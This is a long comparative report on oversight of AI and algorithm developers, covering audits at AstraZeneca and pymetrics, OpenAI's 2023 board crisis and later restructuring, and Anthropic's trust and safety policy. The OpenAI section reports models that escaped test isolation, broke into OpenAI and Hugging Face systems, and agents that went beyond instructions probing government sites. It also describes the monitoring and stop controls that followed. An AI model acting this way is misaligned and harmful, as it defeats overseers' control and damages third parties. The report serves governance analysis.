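The audit took 14 weeks and around 2,000 hours of work, roughly a year's work for one person. Mökander and colleagues attribute all those hours to AstraZeneca's employees and say the auditor's fee, which they do not disclose, was additional. About four full-time staff also coordinated AI governance during 2020 and 2021. This was a lot of work for an audit that Mökander and Floridi call relatively light-touch.

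### Deciding what counted as AI

AstraZeneca first had to decide which systems its principles covered. Its internal auditors feared that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used safely for years. "We are not doing any AI projects," objected one manager, who described their work as large-scale analysis with standard statistics. According to Mökander and colleagues, the company spent "countless meetings" on the question.

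AstraZeneca used examples rather than a definition to show which systems its rules applied to. The rules covered an automated test that helps assign patients to different groups in a clinical trial, because it affects people, but not a statistical test that a researcher runs while analysing data. The company then rated each covered system as low, medium or high risk, according to the harm it could do and how far it acted without human judgement.

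This was a sensible way for staff to classify their own projects, but it didn't produce a complete list of the company's AI systems. The auditors therefore depended on the business to help choose the projects for in-depth review, and they couldn't have checked whether a department had left out its most troubling project. There is no evidence that any department did so.

### Aligning the departments

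AstraZeneca lets its business areas run themselves, and each could develop its own AI rules as long as those rules fitted the principles. The research department built many of its own systems and had a central office to manage data. Its staff often worked with patients' data and thought of risk as harm to patients. The commercial department mostly used analytics software as a sales tool and thought of risk in financial or contractual terms. Two departments could therefore rate the same system's risk differently even if both were careful.

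Both papers distinguish checks on legal compliance from open-ended questions about risk, and would adapt the risk questions to each department. Mökander and Floridi would standardise the compliance checks across the company. Mökander and colleagues doubt that this is always feasible, because laws vary by country and sector, and would instead put every department through a common risk audit. The second approach suits a multinational better, but it makes results harder to compare because each department can justify its own choices.

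Outside suppliers made consistency even harder. When the auditors asked about the data behind one system, an employee replied, "We don't have access to that data," and referred them to the external partner. Both papers warn that managers could avoid strict internal rules by outsourcing risky projects, and recommend adding ethical criteria to the company's existing purchasing checks.

### Reaching staff and measuring results

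After publishing the principles, AstraZeneca spent another year introducing them across the business. Even during the audit, people in some parts of the company did not know about the compliance document. Employees already received many messages about other internal rules. Mökander and Floridi found that communication worked best when senior executives supported it and staff could see how the rules related to their daily work.

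As the audit approached, managers talked to their teams about the principles, and departments developed procedures so they could show they were following them. This is the clearest change the study links to the audit, and it happened before the auditors delivered any results. Several interviewees worried that preparing for the audit was taking attention away from the purpose of the rules.

Nobody established whether the AI systems became safer or fairer, and the researchers did not try to measure this. There are more than 20 proposed measures of fairness, and some conflict. Staff may also learn to improve a score without improving the system. Mökander and Floridi conclude that measures are mainly useful for starting discussions about design. That may be good advice for a development team, but it gives outsiders no way to tell a successful programme from an unsuccessful one.

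### Testing the code at pymetrics

pymetrics, an American startup, had a more technical audit in summer 2020. It screens job applicants with 12 computer games. An employer's best workers play first, and a model learns what distinguishes them from other players. It then looks for applicants who play in similar ways.

The company said that all its models met the four-fifths rule, a US regulatory guideline that the group with the lowest pass rate must pass at least 80 percent as often as the group with the highest. For example, if half the men pass, at least 40 percent of the women must too. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how four computer scientists from Northeastern University tested this claim. They read the company's source code, examined records from seven completed projects, and got the full data for one of them.

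The auditors confirmed that the code applied the rule correctly and did not use race or gender to train the models. They then tried to trick the software with manipulated data, imitating a client that supplied results from a very uniform group of employees. Each time, the software either corrected the bias or failed to produce a model that could pass. They also found that some demographic groups had different patterns of missing game results, which pymetrics replaced with typical values. Filling the gaps in other ways did not substantively change whether the model passed.

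The auditors took unusual care to protect their independence. Under Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, pymetrics paid the university $104,465 in three instalments. The agreement allowed the last payment to arrive after testing had ended, but the auditors say they had all the money before they delivered their findings. pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft and could ask for proprietary information to be removed and any repairs to be mentioned, but it could not edit the findings. The university published the contract, the budget and the final report (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*), with one section removed at the company's request.

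The arrangement was not fully independent. The auditors kept their test methods secret, but the contract had mentioned training data made up entirely of white men, so pymetrics could anticipate one kind of attack. Four pymetrics employees also co-wrote the later academic paper. Wilson and colleagues say these employees did not alter the audit's methods or results.

Critics focused more on what the audit left out. The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to check combined groups such as Black men or Asian women. pymetrics was interested in combined groups but saw a legal risk in choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not require. The auditors also did not examine whether the games predict performance at work, so an applicant could lose a job because of a poor test that had passed its audit. MIT Technology Review's *Auditors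 Are Testing Hiring Algorithms for Bias, but There’s No Easy Fix* (2021) raised the wider concern that such audits may miss some kinds of bias and may not show that a tool picks the best candidates.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* noted that the auditors did not disclose bias statistics for finished models, although their academic paper charts the results for one. Brookings still rated the audit well above one that another hiring company, HireVue, commissioned. HireVue's auditor read documents about a single assessment without analysing the data, and HireVue then misrepresented the result in a press release.

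### What each kind of audit can show

A process audit can find problems that don't show up in code. At AstraZeneca, it showed that departments understood risk differently and that the company knew little about some suppliers' data. A process audit can also improve the rules for systems that nobody has built yet, and it requires less access to trade secrets. But much of its evidence is what staff say and write. If they say they used inclusive data, an auditor still needs to test the model to learn whether it works worse for some patients. Mökander and Floridi accept that a process audit cannot verify the effects of systems that keep learning after their release.

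An audit of a system can check such a claim directly, but only for the versions the auditors receive. Wilson and colleagues did not vouch for later versions of the pymetrics software or for products customised for particular clients. They had to trust that the company had given them representative code, though they watched an employee build and release a model.

Their audit also shows why the two methods work better together. Nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing a model without checking it for bias. pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. Someone who read only the code would have missed these safeguards, and someone who read only the procedures might not have realised that the software had no check of its own. DeepMind's health reviewers had combined the two methods by hiring a lawyer to read contracts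 and a security firm to attack the app.

Neither method helps much if the company chooses an undemanding standard. AstraZeneca's auditors applied the company's own principles, and pymetrics' auditors accepted the company's reading of a government guideline. Both companies volunteered to be audited, whereas newer laws will require audits of some developers of the most capable models. Companies often avoid audits because they fear scrutiny and legal trouble, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021). In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring independent bias audits of some hiring tools, but NYCLU, a civil liberties group, considers it too weak.

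Neither audit is known to have made a company give up something it had a commercial reason to keep, so neither passes the most important test of a working arrangement. The pymetrics audit produced no finding that the company had reason to resist. The pymetrics audit does much better on outside verification, because anyone can read its terms and results. Researchers observing the AstraZeneca audit gave the public a rare view of the process, but the auditors' own report stayed inside the company.

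| Question | AstraZeneca audit, 2021 | pymetrics audit, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the overseers? | AstraZeneca hired a professional services firm. Its internal audit department coordinated the work. | pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 for the work of an academic team. |
| What may they see? | Staff and documents, including projects that the business helped select. They did not review code, datasets or outputs. | Source code, internal manuals, records from seven projects and the full data for one. |
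| What can they stop? | Nothing, as far as the published accounts show. | Nothing. |
| May they publish? | The results went to internal decision-makers. The observing researchers could publish but not name the auditor. | Yes, after a 30-day review, except for proprietary information. |
| Who can change or end the arrangement? | AstraZeneca, which commissioned the audit voluntarily. | Either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice. |
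| What did it change in fact? | It prompted managers to explain the principles and departments to develop procedures. No known AI system changed. | It confirmed that the bias checks worked as described. No known product change followed. |

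## OpenAI: a nonprofit board with power over the company

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. None of the ethics boards, review offices or auditors at other companies had the power to do this. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Two state attorneys general later obtained conditions on OpenAI's new structure, including one that allows a committee of its nonprofit board to stop the release of a model. OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training in August and September 2026, but its public explanations leave the committee's part unclear.

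### A board with a duty to a mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not cover the cost of the research, so in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI capped their returns and reserved any profit above the cap for the nonprofit.

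The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission, whereas an ordinary company's directors answer to shareholders. The board chose its own members. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no board seat or vote.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They held no shares in OpenAI, and with Sutskever they had the four votes needed to dismiss Altman.

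### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November the board announced Altman's dismissal. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but gave no example. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned that evening. Microsoft had learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

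On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the board had not dismissed Altman over wrongdoing or OpenAI's financial or safety practices. Investors pressed the board to reinstate him, and negotiations began.

Altman came to the office on Sunday for more talks, which failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

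On Monday OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured employees that it had jobs for all of them.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up theirs. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. The old board still had every legal power it had held on Friday, but the directors gave way because most employees were about to leave.

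### What the directors knew and why they lost

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but kept the full report private, so outsiders cannot check the findings against the evidence. According to the summary, the firm concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, had led to the dismissal. It found that the previous directors had acted within their authority but hastily, without warning important stakeholders, carrying out a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

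Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. If she is right, the review's distinction between trust and safety is less clear than it sounds, because a board can't oversee safety if it can't trust what the chief executive tells it about safety.

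Sutskever testified in October 2025 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accuses the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. He said he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the outside directors, drawing largely on material from Murati. He also said that the process had been rushed and that the board was inexperienced.

The directors distrusted Altman and had so little to show the public partly because they lacked information. They depended on a few executives for evidence about him, and until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former staff from criticising the company. But missing information alone does not explain why the directors lost, since they believed they knew enough to act and had the votes to do so.

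The evidence that the board prepared poorly is stronger, because the review and Sutskever agree on it. The board named two interim chief executives in three days and never gave employees a specific reason for the dismissal. Staff therefore had to decide whether to support a leader they knew without being able to assess the accusation against him. A fuller explanation might have divided them, but it could also have exposed the directors' sources or led to a lawsuit.

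Employees also had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis threatened the sale. This gave staff a strong reason to want Altman back, but it isn't clear from the letter how many signed for that reason. Employees also had reason to fear that the company would collapse, and many were loyal to Altman.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to leave credible. Few companies could have hired 700 people at once and given them the computing power to continue their work. Microsoft also already supplied OpenAI with money and computing power, so the board could not easily outlast a dispute with it. The outcome was most likely due to both this dependence and the board's poor preparation, which left employees with little reason to stay.

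### The 2025 restructuring

Altman's dismissal and return led OpenAI to try to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 the company proposed to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Not for Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, notes that the nonprofit would have become a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety.

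OpenAI could not adopt this plan on its own, because state attorneys general supervise the assets of charities, and OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit based in California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that the original proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, reviewed the plans for more than a year. She hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

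On 28 October 2025 Jennings announced that she had no objection to a revised plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had won concessions on safety and charitable assets and would not oppose the plan in court. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

The foundation holds only 26 percent of the shares, but it controls the company through its right to appoint and remove every director, a right that OpenAI's agreement with California confirms. Anthropic's trust, by comparison, can appoint only four of Anthropic's seven directors.

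The states also set conditions on how the two boards work. When the company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only the mission. The foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any change that would restrict its powers over the company. The foundation's directors must meet with the attorneys general's offices twice a year, and senior people from the company must meet with them every quarter.

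The foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops its technology. According to Stokel-Walker, the California agreement allows the committee to require changes to safety procedures and to halt the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Altman was a member of the committee in 2024 but left that year.

These terms correct one weakness of the 2023 structure, because OpenAI can no longer remove the nonprofit's powers without warning a public authority. Both attorneys general said they relied on the conditions and could go to court to defend them. Not for Private Gain quotes a statement by Jennings: "We are not shy to go into the courtroom." But the agreements don't address the other causes of the board's defeat. Employees can still leave together, and the board would still have to give them an explanation they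 believe if it decided to stop a popular product.

### Directors who sit on both boards

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control, so they might have to vote against themselves to replace that board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

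The states anticipated part of this objection by requiring the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, joined the foundation's board in September 2026, a month before the deadline. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

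This is a reasonable safeguard for the committee, since its chair has no duty to the company's shareholders. It protects the power to dismiss directors less well, because two people cannot outvote the rest of the foundation's board. The foundation's shares create another conflict that separate directors would not remove. A delayed release could lower the value of its 26 percent stake, and with it the money the foundation has for charity.

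Weissman's argument is harder to assess because the company may drop plans it expects the nonprofit to refuse. Aprill considered the settlement stronger than the earlier proposals but said it was "really hard to know how well a company is governed", since companies do not have to publish much about their governance.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI makes decisions about dangerous capabilities under its own published policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

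A decision passes through three bodies:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, assesses the risks and recommends safeguards.
2. Altman, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
3. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and can halt the release.

The order matters because, on this description, a release does not need the committee's approval. The committee must decide to intervene, so it has to learn of a problem in time. Its evidence comes largely from people who work for Altman. The 2023 directors also depended on executives for information, although the new committee has a narrower task and can ask about one model at a time.

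OpenAI can also change the framework and the teams that apply it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, describes the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's own approach and says the company will continue to develop it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. The team assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the story and said the team still existed. If the newspaper was right, the change could have weakened the evidence that reaches the advisory group and the committee.

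Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in the Critical category, the strictest in its framework, so the company's promise now covered the model's training as well as its release. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and on 1 September it confirmed this in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

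### The pauses of 2026

By then, an incident had shown that a model could do harm before it was released. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

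OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restarted this work case by case. On 18 August it also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this form of training, a model improves by trial and feedback. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it collected more evidence from smaller ones.

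OpenAI reported that these measures were very costly and delayed its research. It estimated that its expanded monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. However, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both still developing models. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not always behave as intended.

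The second pause came on Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future.

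OpenAI later gave a different starting date and cause for the pause. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 covered in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). In this version, a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from that day until 1 October. The company may have stopped some work on the 20th and widened the pause five days later, but this is unclear from the two accounts.

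### Who ordered the pauses

In its August post, OpenAI says "we" slowed down but does not say who made the decision. Condon's report attributes the September decision to OpenAI as a company. Neither account mentions the Safety and Security Committee, so they don't show what role, if any, it played. It could have demanded both pauses, approved them afterwards or simply received a report.

The pauses are also an imperfect test of the committee's power, because OpenAI halted training, while the agreement with California expressly mentions halting a release. The committee can also require other safety measures, which might include pausing training, but no published case shows how far that authority extends.

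Management had its own reasons to act. One of OpenAI's models had attacked another company, lawmakers were pressing AI developers to slow down, and another incident could have harmed OpenAI's business. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI was willing to accept a costly delay, but not that an overseer could impose one on unwilling executives. Dated committee minutes, or a statement from Kolter about what the committee asked for and when, would be much better evidence.

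Under the rules from August, monitoring software alerts the safety, security and research teams within about 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem with a training run. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run immediately, Fortune (2026) reported. This gives employees the authority to pause individual runs, and they can act much faster than a board committee could meet.

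The September incident suggests that the August rule did not yet work as intended. The monitoring system detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run, according to 日本時事新聞. If the rule covered this alert, the teams should have either dismissed it or paused the run well before then.

### What changed afterwards

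On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents should ideally become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that industries such as aviation use to show that a system is safe enough. The post calls this an aspiration, so it did not yet commit OpenAI to a particular standard of proof.

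The November document describes more definite changes. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a connection to the internet and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the isolation. It monitors everything these models do in research. After the September incident, it added blocks in two independent layers so that a single fault should not let a model out.

OpenAI also built a central system called Control Room to stop research work. Once someone gives the order, the system cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. This addresses a weakness that the September delay exposed, but it can't shorten the time people take to decide.

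A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. The first review matters because models that employees use can access the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal messages. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, but if colleagues disagree, the advisory group decides.

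Most of these changes strengthen OpenAI's technical controls and internal procedures. They give the committee more opportunities to intervene, but they do not let outsiders see when it has done so. OpenAI's agreements with embedded assessors, announced in November, may provide some of that information.

At least some safety staff treat the committee as a place to take complaints. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 addressed an open letter to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a mission council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that these bodies held "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". A public reply would show whether the committee will question management about how it treats people who report risks.

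### How the two structures compare

The 2023 board partly met the first condition for a working arrangement, because its members identified what they considered serious problems with the information Altman gave them. But the board reversed its decision to fire him within days, and most of its members left. Outsiders have testimony from two former directors but only a summary of the official review.

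OpenAI's current structure has been in place for just over a year. The company gave up time and money when it paused work in 2026, but no public evidence connects the pauses to a finding or order by the foundation or its committee. The current structure has firmer legal protection than the previous one. The attorneys general also have a right to regular meetings, though these help outsiders only if the officials act on what they learn or make it public.

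| Question | Nonprofit board, November 2023 | Foundation and safety committee, from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the overseers? | The board chose its own members. Its three outside directors held no shares. | Many foundation directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair does not. The foundation owns 26 percent of the company. |
| What may they see? | The board could question executives but depended heavily on what they chose to tell it. | The committee may review how OpenAI develops its technology. The company has not published what the committee sees. |
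| What can they stop? | The board could dismiss the chief executive and controlled the subsidiary. | The foundation can remove every company director. The committee can halt a release. |
| May they publish? | The board announced the dismissal but gave no details. OpenAI later published a summary of the review. | The committee has no known duty to publish its decisions. The attorneys general receive regular updates. |
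| Who can change or end the arrangement? | The directors could be replaced only with their own agreement, but staff and investors forced them to give it. | OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before restricting the foundation's powers. It can revise the Preparedness Framework itself. |
| What did it change in fact? | It removed Altman for four days and lost most of its members. | No public record shows the committee halting a release. Its part in the 2026 pauses is unknown. |

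## Anthropic: a trust that appoints directors and a written safety policy

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. In September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the company announced two checks on itself: a trust that would gradually gain the right to choose most of its directors, and a written policy for handling models that could contribute to a catastrophe. By the time its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Anthropic was one of the most valuable companies in the world.

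The trust influences who sits on Anthropic's board. The policy governs how the company assesses a dangerous model and who approves its release. The trust has a smaller role in the policy than its power over the board might suggest.

### The trustees and the directors they choose

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business has been since 2025. Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form was not enough, because it allows directors to weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them directly accountable to anyone who represents that interest. The company wanted the trust to supply that accountability.

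The trust has five seats. Trustees hold no Anthropic shares and serve one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and serving trustees choose new ones, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). When Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank, became a trustee, Anthropic said that trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic".

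In October 2026 Fontaine's fellow trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined the trust only that January. A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to antagonise its executives, though there is no sign that Cuéllar did anything improper. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for auditors because of this kind of conflict.

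The trust owns a single special share, called Class T, which has no economic value. The share lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Under Anthropic's 2023 plan, the number of directors they could choose grew as time passed and the company raised money, and was to reach a majority within four years.

The trust has used this power to appoint people with experience of running large organisations. Its appointees include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft chief financial officer and White House official, also appears to be a trust appointee. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) inferred this in *Anthropic's corporate structure* by working out who had elected the other directors.

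The trust's fourth director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. The trustees had the right to choose a majority of the board, but for more than four months they had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. According to loops, the chief executive could break a tie under the company's charter. There is no public explanation for the delay in replacing Kreps.

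There is no public case of the trust removing a director or opposing Anthropic's management, though the two sides may have settled disputes in private.

### What the share offering changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1* (2026) calls the company's governance structure "novel" and describes five classes of stock. The public could buy only Class A shares, which have one vote each.

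A single Class F share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. It also lets them fill the three board seats that the trust does not control, one of which investors had filled before the offering. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the founders own about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which will not reduce the founders' voting power.

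The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, also reports that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust elects most of the board. Anthropic therefore does not need an independent committee to nominate directors, and it has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

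The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The prospectus is unclear about who decides whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions. OpenAI's agreement with California names a committee that can halt a release. At Anthropic, the safety policy sets out who decides, and the company can revise that policy far more easily than its charter.

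### The case for the trust, and the doubts

The trust's main advantage is that ordinary shareholders can't vote out trust-appointed directors for being too cautious. The trustees own no shares in the company, so they wouldn't lose money if delaying a product lowered the share price. Amazon and Google, which are business partners as well as investors, hold stock that normally has no vote.

The structure offers less protection against a staff revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Directors who wanted to hold back a major model would have to consider how Anthropic would pay for that computing power.

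The trust's rules are hard to judge because Anthropic has kept important ones private. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reported on 22 October that the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Earlier that month, loops had called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might restrict how the trustees choose directors. The charter requires the company to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

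The most important hidden detail is how others could overrule the trustees. Under the charter that loops examined, nobody could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. But according to Anthropic's 2023 description, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers even if the trustees objected. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This fits with the creation of Class E shares, which let employees vote only on "certain limited matters". If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only when too few employees side with them.

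Frazier called the choice of five people to hold so much power "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz objects to their expertise and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. The current trustees' careers in health, foreign policy, economics and physics support his point, though one of the first trustees was Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Non-specialists can still ask hard questions and hire experts, as DeepMind's health reviewers did, but there is no public information on whether the trust has its own staff or budget.

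### How the safety policy works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026, number 3.4, sets thresholds for four kinds of danger:

- models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons;
- models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind;
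- models that people rely on heavily, and that could sabotage important work if they developed harmful goals;
- models that could automate research, especially research on AI itself.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists differ most for automated research. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this level be able to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders and state-backed thieves could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. For itself, Anthropic promises only specific projects, such as logging and analysing all critical AI development work. It counts this threshold as met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. In November 2026 it announced it had reached the threshold.

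Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and its most dangerous internal ones. In each report, the company must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It may remove sensitive details but must disclose each redaction. Outside evaluators disputed part of the August 2026 report.

A Risk Report goes through these steps:

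1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.
4. They send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and the trust.

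The board and the trust therefore normally learn of a decision after management has made it. However, both must explicitly approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models already make the world about as dangerous. This gives the trust a veto when Anthropic relies on the argument that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use. But the policy does not specify who decides when the argument plays a "major role", so management could avoid the veto by presenting its case differently.

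Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report. Employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to either the Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive who does not report to that officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports and must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a serious safety risk. Anthropic promises not to retaliate or use contracts to stop former staff from raising safety concerns.

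About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Like AstraZeneca's auditors, the firm does not judge whether the results were safe.

### What the revisions changed

Anthropic revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. It keeps a public log of the changes (Anthropic, 2026), so readers can see where it strengthened or weakened its promises.

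| Version | Main change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Doubled the time between rounds of model tests from three months to six | Loosened | To avoid rushed tests of lower quality |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the one for AI research in two | Tightened and clarified | To show which abilities needed more than the existing safeguards |
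| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its security had to withstand | Loosened | It called the revision minor |
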